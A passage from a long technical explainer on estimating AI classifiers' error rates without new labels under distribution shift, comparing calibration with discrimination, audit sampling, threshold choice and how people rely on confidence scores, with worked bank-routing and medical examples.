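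Under label shift, a company can correct the scores without new labels. The filter above blocks 80% of spam and 20% of legitimate email. If it now blocks 32% of all email, the share of spam *x* must satisfy 0.8*x* + 0.2(1 − *x*) = 0.32, which gives *x* = 0.2. The company can then use this share to correct each score with Bayes' rule. Moreo describes a more general procedure, which Saerens and colleagues published in 2002. It corrects the scores using a guess at the new frequency, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. In this example the guesses start at 50%, fall to 39% and then 33%, and eventually settle at 20%.

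However, the company has to know that it is facing label shift. If instead the mix of emails has changed but each email's chance of being spam has not, a score of 0.8 may still mean an 80% chance of spam. Both explanations fit the 320 emails scored 0.8 and the 680 scored 0.2, but label shift implies 160 wrongly blocked emails, while a change in the mix implies 64.

### Why label-free estimates need an assumption

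This problem has no general solution. Imagine two worlds with the same labelled past, the same new messages and the same scores. In one, the bank's departments are unchanged and 95 of the new decisions are wrong. In the other, the bank has moved payment disputes to the cards department and 149 are wrong. A method that uses no new labels gets identical data in both worlds, so it must return the same estimate *ê* in both. By the triangle inequality,

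|*ê* − 95| + |*ê* − 149| ≥ 54,

so the estimate is off by at least 27 errors in one of the worlds. Collecting more unlabelled messages doesn't help, because those would be the same in both worlds too. In the most extreme pair of worlds, every decision is right in one and wrong in the other, and any estimate is off by at least 50 percentage points in one of them.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that labelled past data, the new inputs and an assumption about the change determine an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if they also determine how likely each answer is for each new case. Anyone who knew those probabilities could also build the best possible classifier, so predicting the accuracy and building that classifier are equally hard. Moreo proves a related equivalence between calibrating scores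 on the new stream, estimating the frequency of each answer and estimating the classifier's accuracy. A perfect method for any one of these problems would also solve the other two.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, found the same obstacle for systems that return a set of plausible answers. A system can always include the right answer by returning every option, but such a set is useless. If a system cannot tell two situations apart without new labels and must be reliable in both, it has to return unnecessarily large sets in one of them.

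We can forecast the error rate if we assume either covariate shift or label shift, because each assumption leaves only one possible relation between cases and answers. Under covariate shift, this holds only if the past contains cases like all the new ones. But we can't tell from the data which assumption is true, so no single method can work under both.

### Estimating the error rate from scores and inputs

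In the month discussed earlier, the bank had 300 messages scored 0.99, 300 scored 0.90 and 400 scored 0.70. The average-confidence estimate of 153 errors assumes that the scores are calibrated on the new stream. The bank's labelled sample of 1,000 older messages showed that the scores weren't quite calibrated on the old stream, and two simple methods use this finding.

Difference of confidences (DoC) assumes that the gap between the average score and the accuracy stays the same. In the labelled sample, the average score was 0.905 and the accuracy was 0.894. The average score has now fallen by 0.058 to 0.847, so DoC estimates that accuracy has fallen by the same amount, to 0.836, which means 164 errors. Some versions use regression to learn how much accuracy falls for each point drop in average confidence.

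Reweighting by score assumes that the accuracy at each score has not changed. Messages scored 0.70 are now twice as common as in the labelled sample, so each of the 50 errors found at that score counts twice. The 36 errors at 0.90 count once each, and the 20 at 0.99 count as 0.6 each. The total is 100 + 36 + 12 = 148 errors.

The two methods use the same labels but adjust the original forecast of 153 in opposite directions. DoC corrects only for the old scores being too high on average. But the scores of 0.70 were too low, and those have become more common.

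Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed, takes three steps:

1. Measure the error rate on labelled past cases, say 10%.
2. Find the threshold below which 10% of those cases score, say 0.62.
3. Estimate the new error rate as the share of new cases that score below 0.62.

If 16% of next month's cases score below 0.62, the estimated error rate is 16%. The method assumes only that the share of cases below the old threshold still equals the error rate. The scores needn't be calibrated, and the cases below the threshold needn't be the ones that are wrong. But the method needs finely graded scores, and the bank's scores take only three values, so no threshold has 10.6% of the labelled sample below it.

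Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works in a simple model where a classifier relies partly on a misleading clue, such as a grassy background in photographs of cows, and only the reliability of that clue changes. They also describe a change in the model's other, reliable clue that makes ATC overestimate accuracy.

The methods so far use only a case's score. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kuberski and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, PAPE, that also uses the case's inputs. PAPE first trains a classifier to tell past cases from new ones, then gives large weights to the past cases that the classifier finds typical of the new stream. It recalibrates the scores on the weighted past cases and uses the recalibrated scores to forecast errors in the new stream. In the example of the bank's new branches, past Spanish messages scored 0.90 would get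 a weight of 1.6 and English ones 0.4. Recalibration would then lower the score from 0.90 to 0.864, the correct value.

PAPE assumes covariate shift, and it needs past cases that resemble all the new ones. If the bank had no labelled Spanish messages, PAPE would have nothing to give extra weight to. Białek and colleagues also note that the method fails under concept shift.

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published MOVAL, a tool that adds class-by-class corrections to several of these methods. The corrections assume that past calibration still holds within each predicted class. A class-specific version of ATC, for example, finds a separate threshold for each class the model predicts. This helps when the mix of predicted classes changes, but label shift can also change the accuracy within a predicted class, as it did for the blocked emails above. In one test, Li and colleagues trained a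 classifier on ten kinds of object, some much rarer than others, and then showed it only the two rarest kinds. The class-specific versions reduced the average error of the accuracy estimates from 27.0 to 21.7 percentage points, which is still too large to be of much use.

### Agreement between models

Another group of methods compares the decisions of several models. The simplest version trains two copies of a model on the same data with different random settings, then estimates the error rate as the share of new cases on which they disagree.

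For yes/no decisions, the rate at which two copies disagree equals their error rate only if half of each copy's errors are shared. If each copy is wrong on a share *e* of cases and both are wrong on a share *b*, they disagree on a share 2(*e* − *b*), which equals *e* only when *b* is half of *e*. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time and 80% of its errors are shared, they disagree on only 4% of cases, and the estimate is far too low. Shared errors become more likely when cases contain something that was missing from the copies' common training data.

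Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, try to train a group of checking models that disagree with the original model more often where it is wrong. They treat cases where the group disagrees with the original as errors, then train a new group to keep disagreeing on those cases, which helps it find more errors, and repeat. On one dataset this reduced the error in estimated accuracy by at least 70% compared with earlier methods. Their guarantee requires the checking models to be mostly right where the original is right, and either right or varied in their answers where it is wrong. An operator can't confirm either condition without labels.

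*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) takes many models and plots how often each pair agrees on new data against how often it agrees on old data. The points often lie close to a straight line. When they do, the models' accuracies tend to lie on a line with the same slope and intercept, so one can estimate a model's new accuracy from its old accuracy. If new agreement is 0.9 times old agreement minus 0.05, a model that was 90% accurate should now be 76% accurate. The operator can check without labels whether the agreement points form a line, but has to assume that accuracy follows the same one. The paper found that it did across many neural networks and datasets but doesn't claim that it always does. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to foundation models, which are large models with broad training.

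A foundation model can also serve as an outside check. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines an image classifier's predictions with a foundation model's and measures how well the classifier agrees with the combination. This assumes that the foundation model stays reliable where the classifier doesn't. Over 18 test sets, its performance estimates were off by an average of 6.53 percentage points, against 6.72 for the best existing method. With a different foundation model, the average error was 7.32, so the choice between the two foundation models made more difference than the choice between the two methods.

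### How the methods compare in tests

The tests in this table compared the estimated accuracy with the true one after a change in the data. All figures are average errors in percentage points:

| Test | Average confidence | DoC | ATC | Another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural changes (Garg and colleagues) | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 6.2 (disagreement of two copies) |
| Objects of unfamiliar subtypes (Garg and colleagues) | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 | 29.6 (disagreement of two copies) |
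| Objects and skin lesions, 197 changes (MOVAL, Li and colleagues) | 7.3 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 (class-specific ATC on rescaled scores) |

ATC did best of the three standard methods in every row, but no method did well on unfamiliar subtypes. In that test, a classifier learned broad object categories from some of their subtypes and then had to classify objects from other subtypes.

ATC's advantage doesn't carry over to tabular data. Białek and colleagues tested seven methods on 959 combinations of model and US census data, using yes/no tasks such as predicting whether someone is employed. They trained the models on 2015 data, gave the methods labeled data from 2016, and tested them on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. They measured errors in units of the variation in accuracy expected by chance in a batch. Even a perfect forecast would miss by about 0.8 units on average if the model's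 underlying accuracy hadn't changed. PAPE's average error was 0.99, compared with 1.13 for average confidence after ordinary recalibration and 1.58 for ATC, which was only slightly better than assuming that accuracy hadn't changed (1.68). For the F1 score, ATC was worse than assuming no change. PAPE's lead over average confidence is consistent but small, since one unit is only about 0.9 percentage points for a model that is 80% accurate.

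In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) tested the methods on three public collections of chest X-rays. Accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.7 points on new images from the collection used for training, and by about 5 points on images from the other two. The researchers also added white bars to images, mostly those of patients with fluid around the lungs, and trained a classifier that learned to rely on the bars. When they made the bars misleading in more of the test images, all the methods detected that accuracy was falling but underestimated the drop. All of them also performed poorly when the researchers varied the share of patients with the condition from 5% to 95%.

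The largest differences between methods come from a November 2026 radar study, *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used 71 recordings from a coastal radar in China that looked for buoys and ships in calm and rough seas. They trained one detector on each of eight recordings and estimated its error rate on the other 70. On the two-class task, estimates from average confidence, reweighting, DoC and ATC were off by an average of 27 to 32 percentage points, because the detectors were often confident and wrong when the sea changed. These figures are larger because the averages give recordings with high error rates the same weight as the more common ones with low error rates. Two versions of a new method were off by an average of 3.8 and 2.2 points.

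The new method assumes that each class is as common as it was in training. Suppose 20% of the training echoes came from targets, and a detector labels 50 of 1,000 new echoes as targets and 950 as background, each with a probability of 0.95. Average confidence gives an estimated error rate of 5%. The new method requires 200 targets, so it relabels 150 of the background echoes as targets, choosing those that conflict least with the detector's probabilities. Each relabelled echo counts as 0.95 of an error and each of the others as 0.05, so the estimate is 18.5%.

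This works well if the missing targets are present but hidden by the waves. If there are fewer ships, the detector may be working well, and the 18.5% is a false alarm. The correction for label shift assumes instead that targets look the same as before but their frequency may have changed, so the same 50 detections would be attributed to less traffic. The small errors in the radar study therefore depend on its recordings containing each class in roughly the same proportion as the training data, as Zang and colleagues assume.

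### Checking a few new labels

An operator who can label even a few hundred new cases doesn't need any of these assumptions. If the cases are a random sample of the new stream, the share of errors among them is an unbiased estimate of the stream's error rate. At an error rate of 10%, a sample of 400 gives a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/400) = 0.015, so the 95% interval is about ±3 percentage points. That would usually be enough for the bank to notice the extra 54 errors per thousand after it moved payment disputes. With a sample of 100, the interval would be about ±6 points, and the bank would miss the increase more often.

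Scores can make such an audit more precise. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and it starts with the forecast for the whole stream, then adds the average gap between outcome and forecast in the audited sample:

estimate = average of (1 − *sᵢ*) over the stream + average of [*Wⱼ* − (1 − *sⱼ*)] over the audit,

where *W* is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, as before. Suppose the scores forecast an error rate of 9.5% for the whole stream. In an audit of 400 decisions, they imply 34 errors, but staff find 48. The gap is 14/400, or 3.5 points, so the corrected estimate is 13.0%. The audit alone would have given 48/400 = 12.0%, which is probably too low because the sample happened to contain more high-scoring decisions than the stream as a whole.

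The estimate is unbiased even if the scores are badly wrong, because any average error in the forecast also appears in the gap and cancels out. However, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) points out that inaccurate scores can make the estimate less precise than using the labels alone. The usual remedy is to multiply the predictions by a weight *λ* in both averages. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the result is unbiased for any fixed *λ* and, with a suitable choice, at least as precise as using the labels alone. At *λ* = 0 the estimate uses only the labels, and the best weight is 1 when the scores are calibrated and the stream is large.

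Even calibrated scores save the bank few labels. With labels alone, the variance per label is *e*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the error rate. With calibrated scores and a large stream, it is the average of *s*(1 − *s*). The difference between them is the variance of the scores:

*e*(1 − *e*) = average of *s*(1 − *s*) + variance of *s*.

For the bank, the variance in errors is 0.086. The scores account for 0.012 of this, or 14%, which comes from differences between groups, such as the higher error rate at 0.70 than at 0.99. About 344 labels used with the scores therefore give as precise an estimate of the error rate as 400 labels without them. The remaining 0.074 is variance among cases with the same score. About one in ten decisions with a calibrated score of 0.90 is wrong, and the score misses the outcome of those decisions by 0.90 but can't be used to tell which ones they will be.

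*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that, in general, the method helps a lot when the predictions are close to the individual outcomes in squared error. Suppose a second model checks each of the bank's decisions. In every 1,000, it catches 75 of the 100 errors and wrongly flags 25 correct decisions, so it is wrong about 50. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) implies that, in a large stream, using its verdicts would reduce the variance per label from 0.09 to 0.05, so the operator would need about 44% fewer labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that uninformative predictions do not reduce the number of labels needed.

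### Labels from only the doubtful cases

Many organisations already have a steady supply of new labels, because staff review the decisions with low scores. These labels aren't a random sample, so using them to correct the forecast could bias it.

Suppose the bank had checked only the 200 decisions scored 0.70 in its labelled sample. The scores implied 60 errors among them and staff found 50, so the error rate was 5 points lower than forecast. If the bank had applied this gap to the whole stream, it would have lowered its forecast from 95 errors per thousand to 45. The actual figure was 106, because the decisions scored 0.99 and 0.90 had more errors than forecast. Checking only the decisions scored 0.70 would never reveal the effects of a reorganisation that changed only high-scoring decisions.

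Most research on prediction-powered inference assumes that the choice of cases to label doesn't depend on earlier results, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), although newer methods allow the choice to depend on them. The simplest solution for the bank is to also check some high-scoring decisions at random and weight each label by the number of decisions it represents. If staff check every decision scored 0.70 and one in ten of the others, each error found in the second group counts as ten. On average, the weighted total in the bank's sample would be the correct 106.

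This plan takes 280 labels, and its estimate would typically be off by about 21 errors. A simple random sample of 280 would be off by only about 16, because it includes more of the high-scoring decisions. But the random sample would leave most of the 50 errors among decisions scored 0.70 uncorrected, while staff who review all those decisions can correct all 50 errors.

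## Calibration versus telling right decisions from wrong ones

Reviewing low-scoring decisions is worthwhile only if errors are more common among them, and calibration doesn't guarantee that. Scores can be calibrated even if every decision gets the same one, as the earlier example with the bank's overall accuracy showed. To choose which messages to check, staff also need scores with good discrimination, which is how well scores separate right decisions from wrong ones, whatever their absolute level.

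### One classifier, four sets of scores

ICLR's blog post shows the difference with an image classifier that is right half the time. The classifier's decisions never change in this example. Only the scorer changes, meaning the component that attaches a confidence score to each decision. For 1,000 images, accepting only those with the highest score gives these results:

| Scores | Errors forecast | Errors found | Accuracy of accepted decisions |
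|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every image | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 0.6 for one half, 0.4 for the other | 500 | 500 | 60% |
| 0.8 for one half, 0.2 for the other | 500 | 500 | 80% |
| 0.9 for one half, 0.7 for the other | 200 | 500 | 80% |

The scorers in the top three rows are all calibrated and correctly forecast 500 errors, so an operator who only wanted the error rate could use any of them. But the constant score of 0.5 doesn't show which images the classifier is more likely to get right. With the scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the operator can identify the half of the images for which the classifier is right four times out of five.

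The scorer in the bottom row divides the images into the same halves as the 0.8/0.2 scorer, but its scores are too high. Suppose the operator wants the accepted decisions to be 80% accurate. The average score over all the images is 0.8, so if the operator trusted the scores, they would accept everything and get 50% accuracy. If they checked the scores against labels, they would find that decisions scored 0.9 are right 80% of the time and those scored 0.7 only 20%. They would then set the threshold between the two and do as well as with the calibrated 0.8/0.2 scores.

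Discrimination therefore limits how good the accepted decisions can be, and calibration lets an operator choose a threshold without labels. ICLR's post gives a general argument for this. If scores always rise with the true probability of being right, an operator with enough labels can find a threshold that works as well as one based on the true probabilities, no matter how poorly calibrated the scores are.

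Many papers blur this distinction, according to the post. Guo and colleagues' 2017 paper on neural networks, for example, motivates calibration with a medical system that should pass a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. Researchers call this selective classification: the system decides some cases and abstains on the rest. Selective classification depends on discrimination, and improving calibration can make it worse. The post cites evidence that this can happen with label smoothing, a training method that discourages a model from giving any class a probability near 1.

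### Measuring discrimination

The usual measure of how well scores tell right decisions from wrong ones is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The AUROC is 1 if every right decision scores above every wrong one, and 0.5 if the scores rank decisions no better than chance.

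With the scores of 0.8 and 0.2, 80% of right decisions are in the higher-scoring half and 80% of wrong ones are in the lower-scoring half. A randomly chosen right decision therefore scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They tie with probability 0.32, and a tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.60 for the scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.50 for the constant score. The overconfident scores of 0.9 and 0.7 also have an AUROC of 0.80, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

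Recalibration therefore usually can't fix poor discrimination. Platt scaling with a positive slope changes every score but keeps their order, so the AUROC stays the same.

If scores are calibrated, an operator can use them to forecast the AUROC as well as the error rate. The bank's scores imply an AUROC of about 0.82, but it was 0.72 in the sample that staff labelled, mainly because of the extra errors among decisions scored 0.99.

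AUROC covers every possible threshold, but an operator uses only one at a time. It also ignores overall accuracy. A system that is right 99% of the time and gives every decision the same score has an AUROC of 0.5, yet few operators would prefer the image classifier to it. A plot of accuracy against coverage, the share of decisions that a threshold accepts, is more practical. The bank's plot would have three points:

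| Lowest accepted score | Coverage | Errors forecast among accepted | Accuracy forecast | Accuracy in the labelled sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50% | 5 | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| 0.90 | 80% | 35 | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| 0.70 | 100% | 95 | 90.5% | 89.4% |

If the scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.90 lets staff correct nearly two thirds of the errors by reading 200 messages. About 35 of the 800 accepted decisions are still wrong, a rate of 4.4%, but staff can't tell from the scores which ones. To find them all, staff would have to read all 800 messages, including about 765 that went to the right department.

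A higher threshold makes the accepted group smaller and more accurate, but it doesn't identify the remaining errors. Calibrated scores could identify every error only if they were all 0 or 1. Decisions that share a calibrated score between 0 and 1 include both right and wrong ones. Rafe and Das's review budget and Ibrahim and Zaki's routing of doubtful texts to a larger model also reduce the number of errors that get through without identifying those that remain.

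### Calibration without knowledge of the subject

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can have a long record of calibrated forecasts without understanding anything about the subject. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature. Each day, the forecaster announces a probability of rain and then finds out whether it rained. Nature chooses the weather and may do so to make the forecasts look bad.

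If the forecaster follows a fixed rule that involves no chance, an adversary who controls the weather can work out every forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5, and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 0.5. For example, it rains on all the days with a forecast of 0.3 and on none of the days with a forecast of 0.7.

However, if the forecaster can choose each forecast partly at random, there is a method by which the forecasts and the frequencies of rain will almost certainly end up as close together as the forecaster likes, whatever the weather.

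The same two researchers give a short proof in a survey, *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice* (2011). Suppose the forecaster knew Nature's strategy, including the odds of any random choices but not their results. The forecaster could then calibrate by working out the chance of rain on the next day, given the weather so far, and announcing it rounded to the nearest value on a fine grid. The minimax theorem from game theory covers the case where the forecaster doesn't know the strategy. In a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player with a good reply to every known strategy also has a single randomised strategy that does as well, on average, against all of them. The forecaster can use that strategy without knowing anything about the weather.

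Their survey also shows that a forecast can be calibrated without distinguishing rainy days from dry ones. If it rains every second day, forecasting a 0.5 chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is alternating correctly between 0 and 1. Forecasts that alternate correctly between 0.1 and 0.9 are not calibrated, but they are much more useful than 0.5 to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

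Stricter tests don't solve the problem. An examiner could demand calibration separately on even-numbered days, on days after rain, and on the days picked out by any other rule a computer could apply. According to the survey, a forecaster with no knowledge can meet all these demands at once. The survey also describes a theorem by Sandroni about any test that reaches a verdict after a limited number of days. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass such a test with high probability, so can one who knows nothing.

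Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster or an AI system can tell cases apart, though bad calibration is still evidence against that ability. A decision model with fixed weights isn't calibrated in the way the theorem describes, because it doesn't adjust its scores after each outcome. But an operator who regularly recalibrates a model is doing something similar, and the scores may then be calibrated because of the labels used to recalibrate them and not because the model can tell the cases apart well.

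The theorem doesn't help an operator who is still waiting for labels. The forecaster needs past outcomes to choose the next forecast, and Foster and Vohra describe calibration as a guarantee that the forecasts will fit past outcomes when someone looks back from the distant future. The bank has no outcomes for its 1,000 messages, so it can't use the method on them. Labels that arrived months later could improve only the forecasts for messages received after that.

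### Choosing a threshold

Like the lender described earlier, the bank can set a threshold without labels if its scores are calibrated and it knows what errors and checks cost. Suppose a misrouted message still costs £4, and having a clerk check a message and correct any mistake costs £0.60. Checking a decision with score *s* is worthwhile if 4 × (1 − *s*) is more than 0.60, which is true when *s* is below 0.85. The bank should therefore accept decisions scored 0.90 or 0.99 and check those scored 0.70.

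Many developers skip this calculation and use the software's default cutoff. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, noticed people using the default of 0.50 without checking whether it suited their task. They give the example of a model that assigns a 0.40 probability of failure to every failure and 0.10 to every success. A cutoff of 0.30 would separate them perfectly, but the default would catch no failures.

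Even with calibrated probabilities, a cutoff of 0.50 usually doesn't maximize the F1 score, which Husain and Saha used to compare models. F1 equals twice the number of true positives divided by the number of flagged cases plus the number of positive cases. Flagging one more case that has probability *p* of being positive adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 if *p* is more than half of the current F1. If the best achievable F1 is 0.8, the cutoff should be about 0.4.

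Husain and Saha tested six decision models on 100 logs from an AI agent that handles apartment rentals. People had labelled each log as a pass or a fail. A log might fail, for example, because the agent hadn't made a booking. They wanted precision and recall of at least 80% for an automatic alert system. Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1-ultra and OpenAI's Decisions API could meet both targets at some cutoff, but Jev, Liquid's d1 and Cloudflare's Clef Flash could not. Adjusting the cutoff improved F1 more for d1 and Clef Flash than for the three successful models, but it couldn't make up for their weaker ability to tell passes from fails.

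The test was small, so some models may have passed or failed by chance. Even if half of the 100 logs contained failures, a measured recall of 80% would have a 95% interval from about 69% to 91%. Husain and Saha, like Rafe and Das, recommend testing a cutoff on cases that weren't used to choose it. They suggest choosing it on four fifths of the logs, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every log has been in the test group.

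Levin (2026), in *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*, quotes a guide in which OpenAI likewise tells developers using its service to set thresholds with labelled examples from their application. Companies may already have such examples, for instance in a record of which team resolved each support ticket. Levin warns developers to check that these records are correct and contain answers to the same question they are asking the model.

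Snowflake's experiment with consumer complaints followed this approach on a larger scale. Snowflake tested its own decision model, so it has an interest in a good result. But the test was well designed: it used 300 complaints to choose a cutoff and 3,000 later ones to test it. The chosen cutoff was the one that accepted the most complaints while keeping measured errors among them to 5% or less, with at least 100 accepted. It came out at about 0.906. On the 3,000 test complaints, it compared with an arbitrary cutoff of 0.8 as follows:

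| Cutoff | Accepted | Errors among accepted | Sent to review | Errors among reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.906 | 1,524 | 55 (3.6%) | 1,476 | 307 (20.8%) |
| 0.8 | 2,340 | 158 (6.8%) | 660 | 204 (30.9%) |

The scores clearly helped to tell right decisions from wrong ones, since errors were almost six times as common among the reviewed complaints as among the accepted ones at the higher cutoff. Lowering the cutoff to 0.8 would save staff from reading 816 complaints but let through another 103 errors. Snowflake didn't assume that a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of being right, and didn't need to because it had labels.

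The 300 complaints used to choose the cutoff were too few to establish that it would keep errors below 5%. Of the 131 that met the cutoff, the model got 6 wrong, or 4.6%, and the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 2% to 10%. In the larger test, the upper limit was 4.5%. Snowflake was also lucky that the later complaints were easier for the model, whose overall accuracy was 87.9% on them and 82.7% on the complaints used to choose the cutoff. If the later ones had been harder, the same cutoff could have let through more errors than Snowflake wanted.

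### Passing cases to doctors

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India tests AI models on difficult diagnoses from medical images. Datta, Buchireddygari, Kaza and colleagues (2025) introduced the lab's first benchmark in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* and used it to compare models with human experts. In November 2025, the lab reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's model got 51% of the cases right, while trainees got 45% and qualified radiologists got 83%.

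The second version, RadLE 2.0, also tests whether a model can tell when to leave a case to a radiologist. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the method. Sixteen models diagnosed 200 cases and rated their confidence from 0 to 4, or answered "I don't know". A high-confidence answer earns full points if it is right and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero.

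The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 per case. A highly confident answer with probability *p* of being right earns 10 × (2*p* − 1) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above one half. A model that was always highly confident and right on half of the cases would get about 0 points. If it had the same accuracy but a scorer as good as the 0.8/0.2 one, it could answer only the half of the cases with the higher confidence scores and get about 600.

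The radiologists scored 988.7 and the highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the models, almost equal to the radiologists', but Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at identifying which cases to hand over. According to the researchers, several models would have scored much higher if they had answered "I don't know" more often. Open-weight models and models trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

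However, a high score on RadLE 2.0 isn't evidence of calibration. If gains and losses shrink equally at lower confidence levels, a model does best by claiming the highest confidence whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. A model that honestly reported moderate confidence in a diagnosis with a 60% chance of being right would earn fewer points on average.

### What people do with the scores

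Scores can also mislead the people who see them. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) reports 15 cases in which people judged whether a patient had cancer, with and without an AI system that displayed its confidence. People did better with the system's help on all 12 cases it got right, and worse on all three it got wrong. For one patient with cancer, 86% of people were right on their own, but only 46% were right after seeing the system's wrong answer displayed with 94% confidence.

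That error is consistent with well-calibrated scores. Nine of the 15 answers had a confidence above 90%, and eight of those were right, about as many as you would expect from calibrated scores. The high scores encouraged people to follow the system on all nine, including the one where they should have overruled it.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing doctors how well a system has performed on past cases similar to the current one. It cites a study of 272 people in which this information improved decisions, but a statement of the system's overall accuracy did not.

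The original study, which Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) published as *Beyond Predictions*, was not about medicine. American adults guessed whether 40 people in California earned more or less than $80,000 a year. Some had help from a classifier that was right on 32 of the 40:

| What participants saw | Average share of right answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's decision | 79.0% |
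| The decision and the AI's overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| The decision and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |
| The decision and the AI's confidence score | 82.5% |

Only the groups that saw confidence scores or accuracy on similar people did significantly better than those without AI. Each group had only about 50 participants, so stating the overall accuracy may also help slightly (95% interval about −2 to +5 percentage points). Seeing confidence scores helped at least as much as seeing accuracy on similar people, though the abstract of the 2026 article doesn't mention this.

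Overall accuracy, like a score of 0.5 on every image, is the same for every case, so it can't help anyone decide which decisions to overrule. Telling participants the AI's overall accuracy raised their odds of following the AI by about a third, both when it was right and when it was wrong, although only the increase for right decisions was statistically significant.

The 2026 article also describes the information about similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was confident and wrong, but the original results don't support this well. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with misleadingly high figures and half with low ones. For errors with high figures, the odds of following the AI were 2.8 times as high among participants who saw confidence scores as among those who saw only the decision, and 1.9 times as high among those who saw the accuracy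 on similar people. Both kinds of information therefore made people more likely to accept a confident error, and the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. For errors with low figures, both kinds helped, reducing the odds of following the AI by about 40%.

Experts are worth involving in a decision because they may know something the model doesn't. If they only followed the scores, an operator could automate the decisions and save their time. *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024) points to work by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez showing that predictions calibrated on the model's own information aren't always enough for such an expert to find the best policy. For example, a radiologist who has read a patient's history needs to know how often the system is right about patients with that history, which may be quite different from its accuracy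 over everyone with the same score.

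## Cases with the same score and different risks

A calibrated score of 0.90 fixes P(right | score = 0.90), the share of right decisions among all cases with that score. It doesn't fix P(right | features), the chance that the decision is right given everything in the input, such as a patient's age or the wording of a message. The first is an average of the second:

P(right | score = *s*) = average of P(right | features) over the cases scored *s*.

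Many different sets of chances average 0.90, and this is where the step from a rate to a single case fails.

Suppose 1,000 of the bank's decisions have a score of 0.90. In 800 of them the message is about one product, and the model is right 99% of the time. The other 200 messages mention two products, and there it is right only 54% of the time:

| Type of message | Decisions | Right | Errors forecast | Errors found |
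|---|---|---|---|---|
| One product | 800 | 792 | 80 | 8 |
| Two products | 200 | 108 | 20 | 92 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 100 |

The score is calibrated and the overall forecast is exactly right, yet the score is misleading for every message. It is 9 points too low for the first type and 36 points too high for the second. A clerk could find 92 of the 100 errors by checking only the fifth of the messages that contain a second product name. The reliability diagram doesn't show this difference, and the ECE is zero.

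*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example. A language model gives all its answers a confidence of 0.8, and 80% of them are right. All the wrong answers come from confusing minutes with hours. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but anyone who knew about the confusion could predict every error.

### Grouping loss

Grouping loss measures this hidden spread. For the Brier score, it is the variance of the cases' true probabilities around the average for their score. In the bank's example it is

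0.8 × 0.09² + 0.2 × 0.36² = 0.0324.

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) splits the expected Brier score into calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss. The irreducible loss would remain even if every case's score were its true probability. For the bank's 1,000 decisions the three terms are 0 + 0.0324 + 0.0576 = 0.09, so over a third of the squared error comes from differences in true probability between cases with the same score. The split between grouping loss and irreducible loss depends on which features count as known. In the minutes-and-hours example, the type of question determines whether the answer is right, so the irreducible loss is zero and the whole Brier score of 0.16 is grouping loss.

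Recalibration can't reduce grouping loss, because it gives the same new score to all cases that had the same old one. If the model in that example had started with a confidence of 0.9, correcting it to 0.8 would lower the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16, and recalibration couldn't lower it further. Perez-Lebel and his co-authors prove that grouping loss stays the same if recalibration keeps different scores different, and that it can rise if recalibration merges them.

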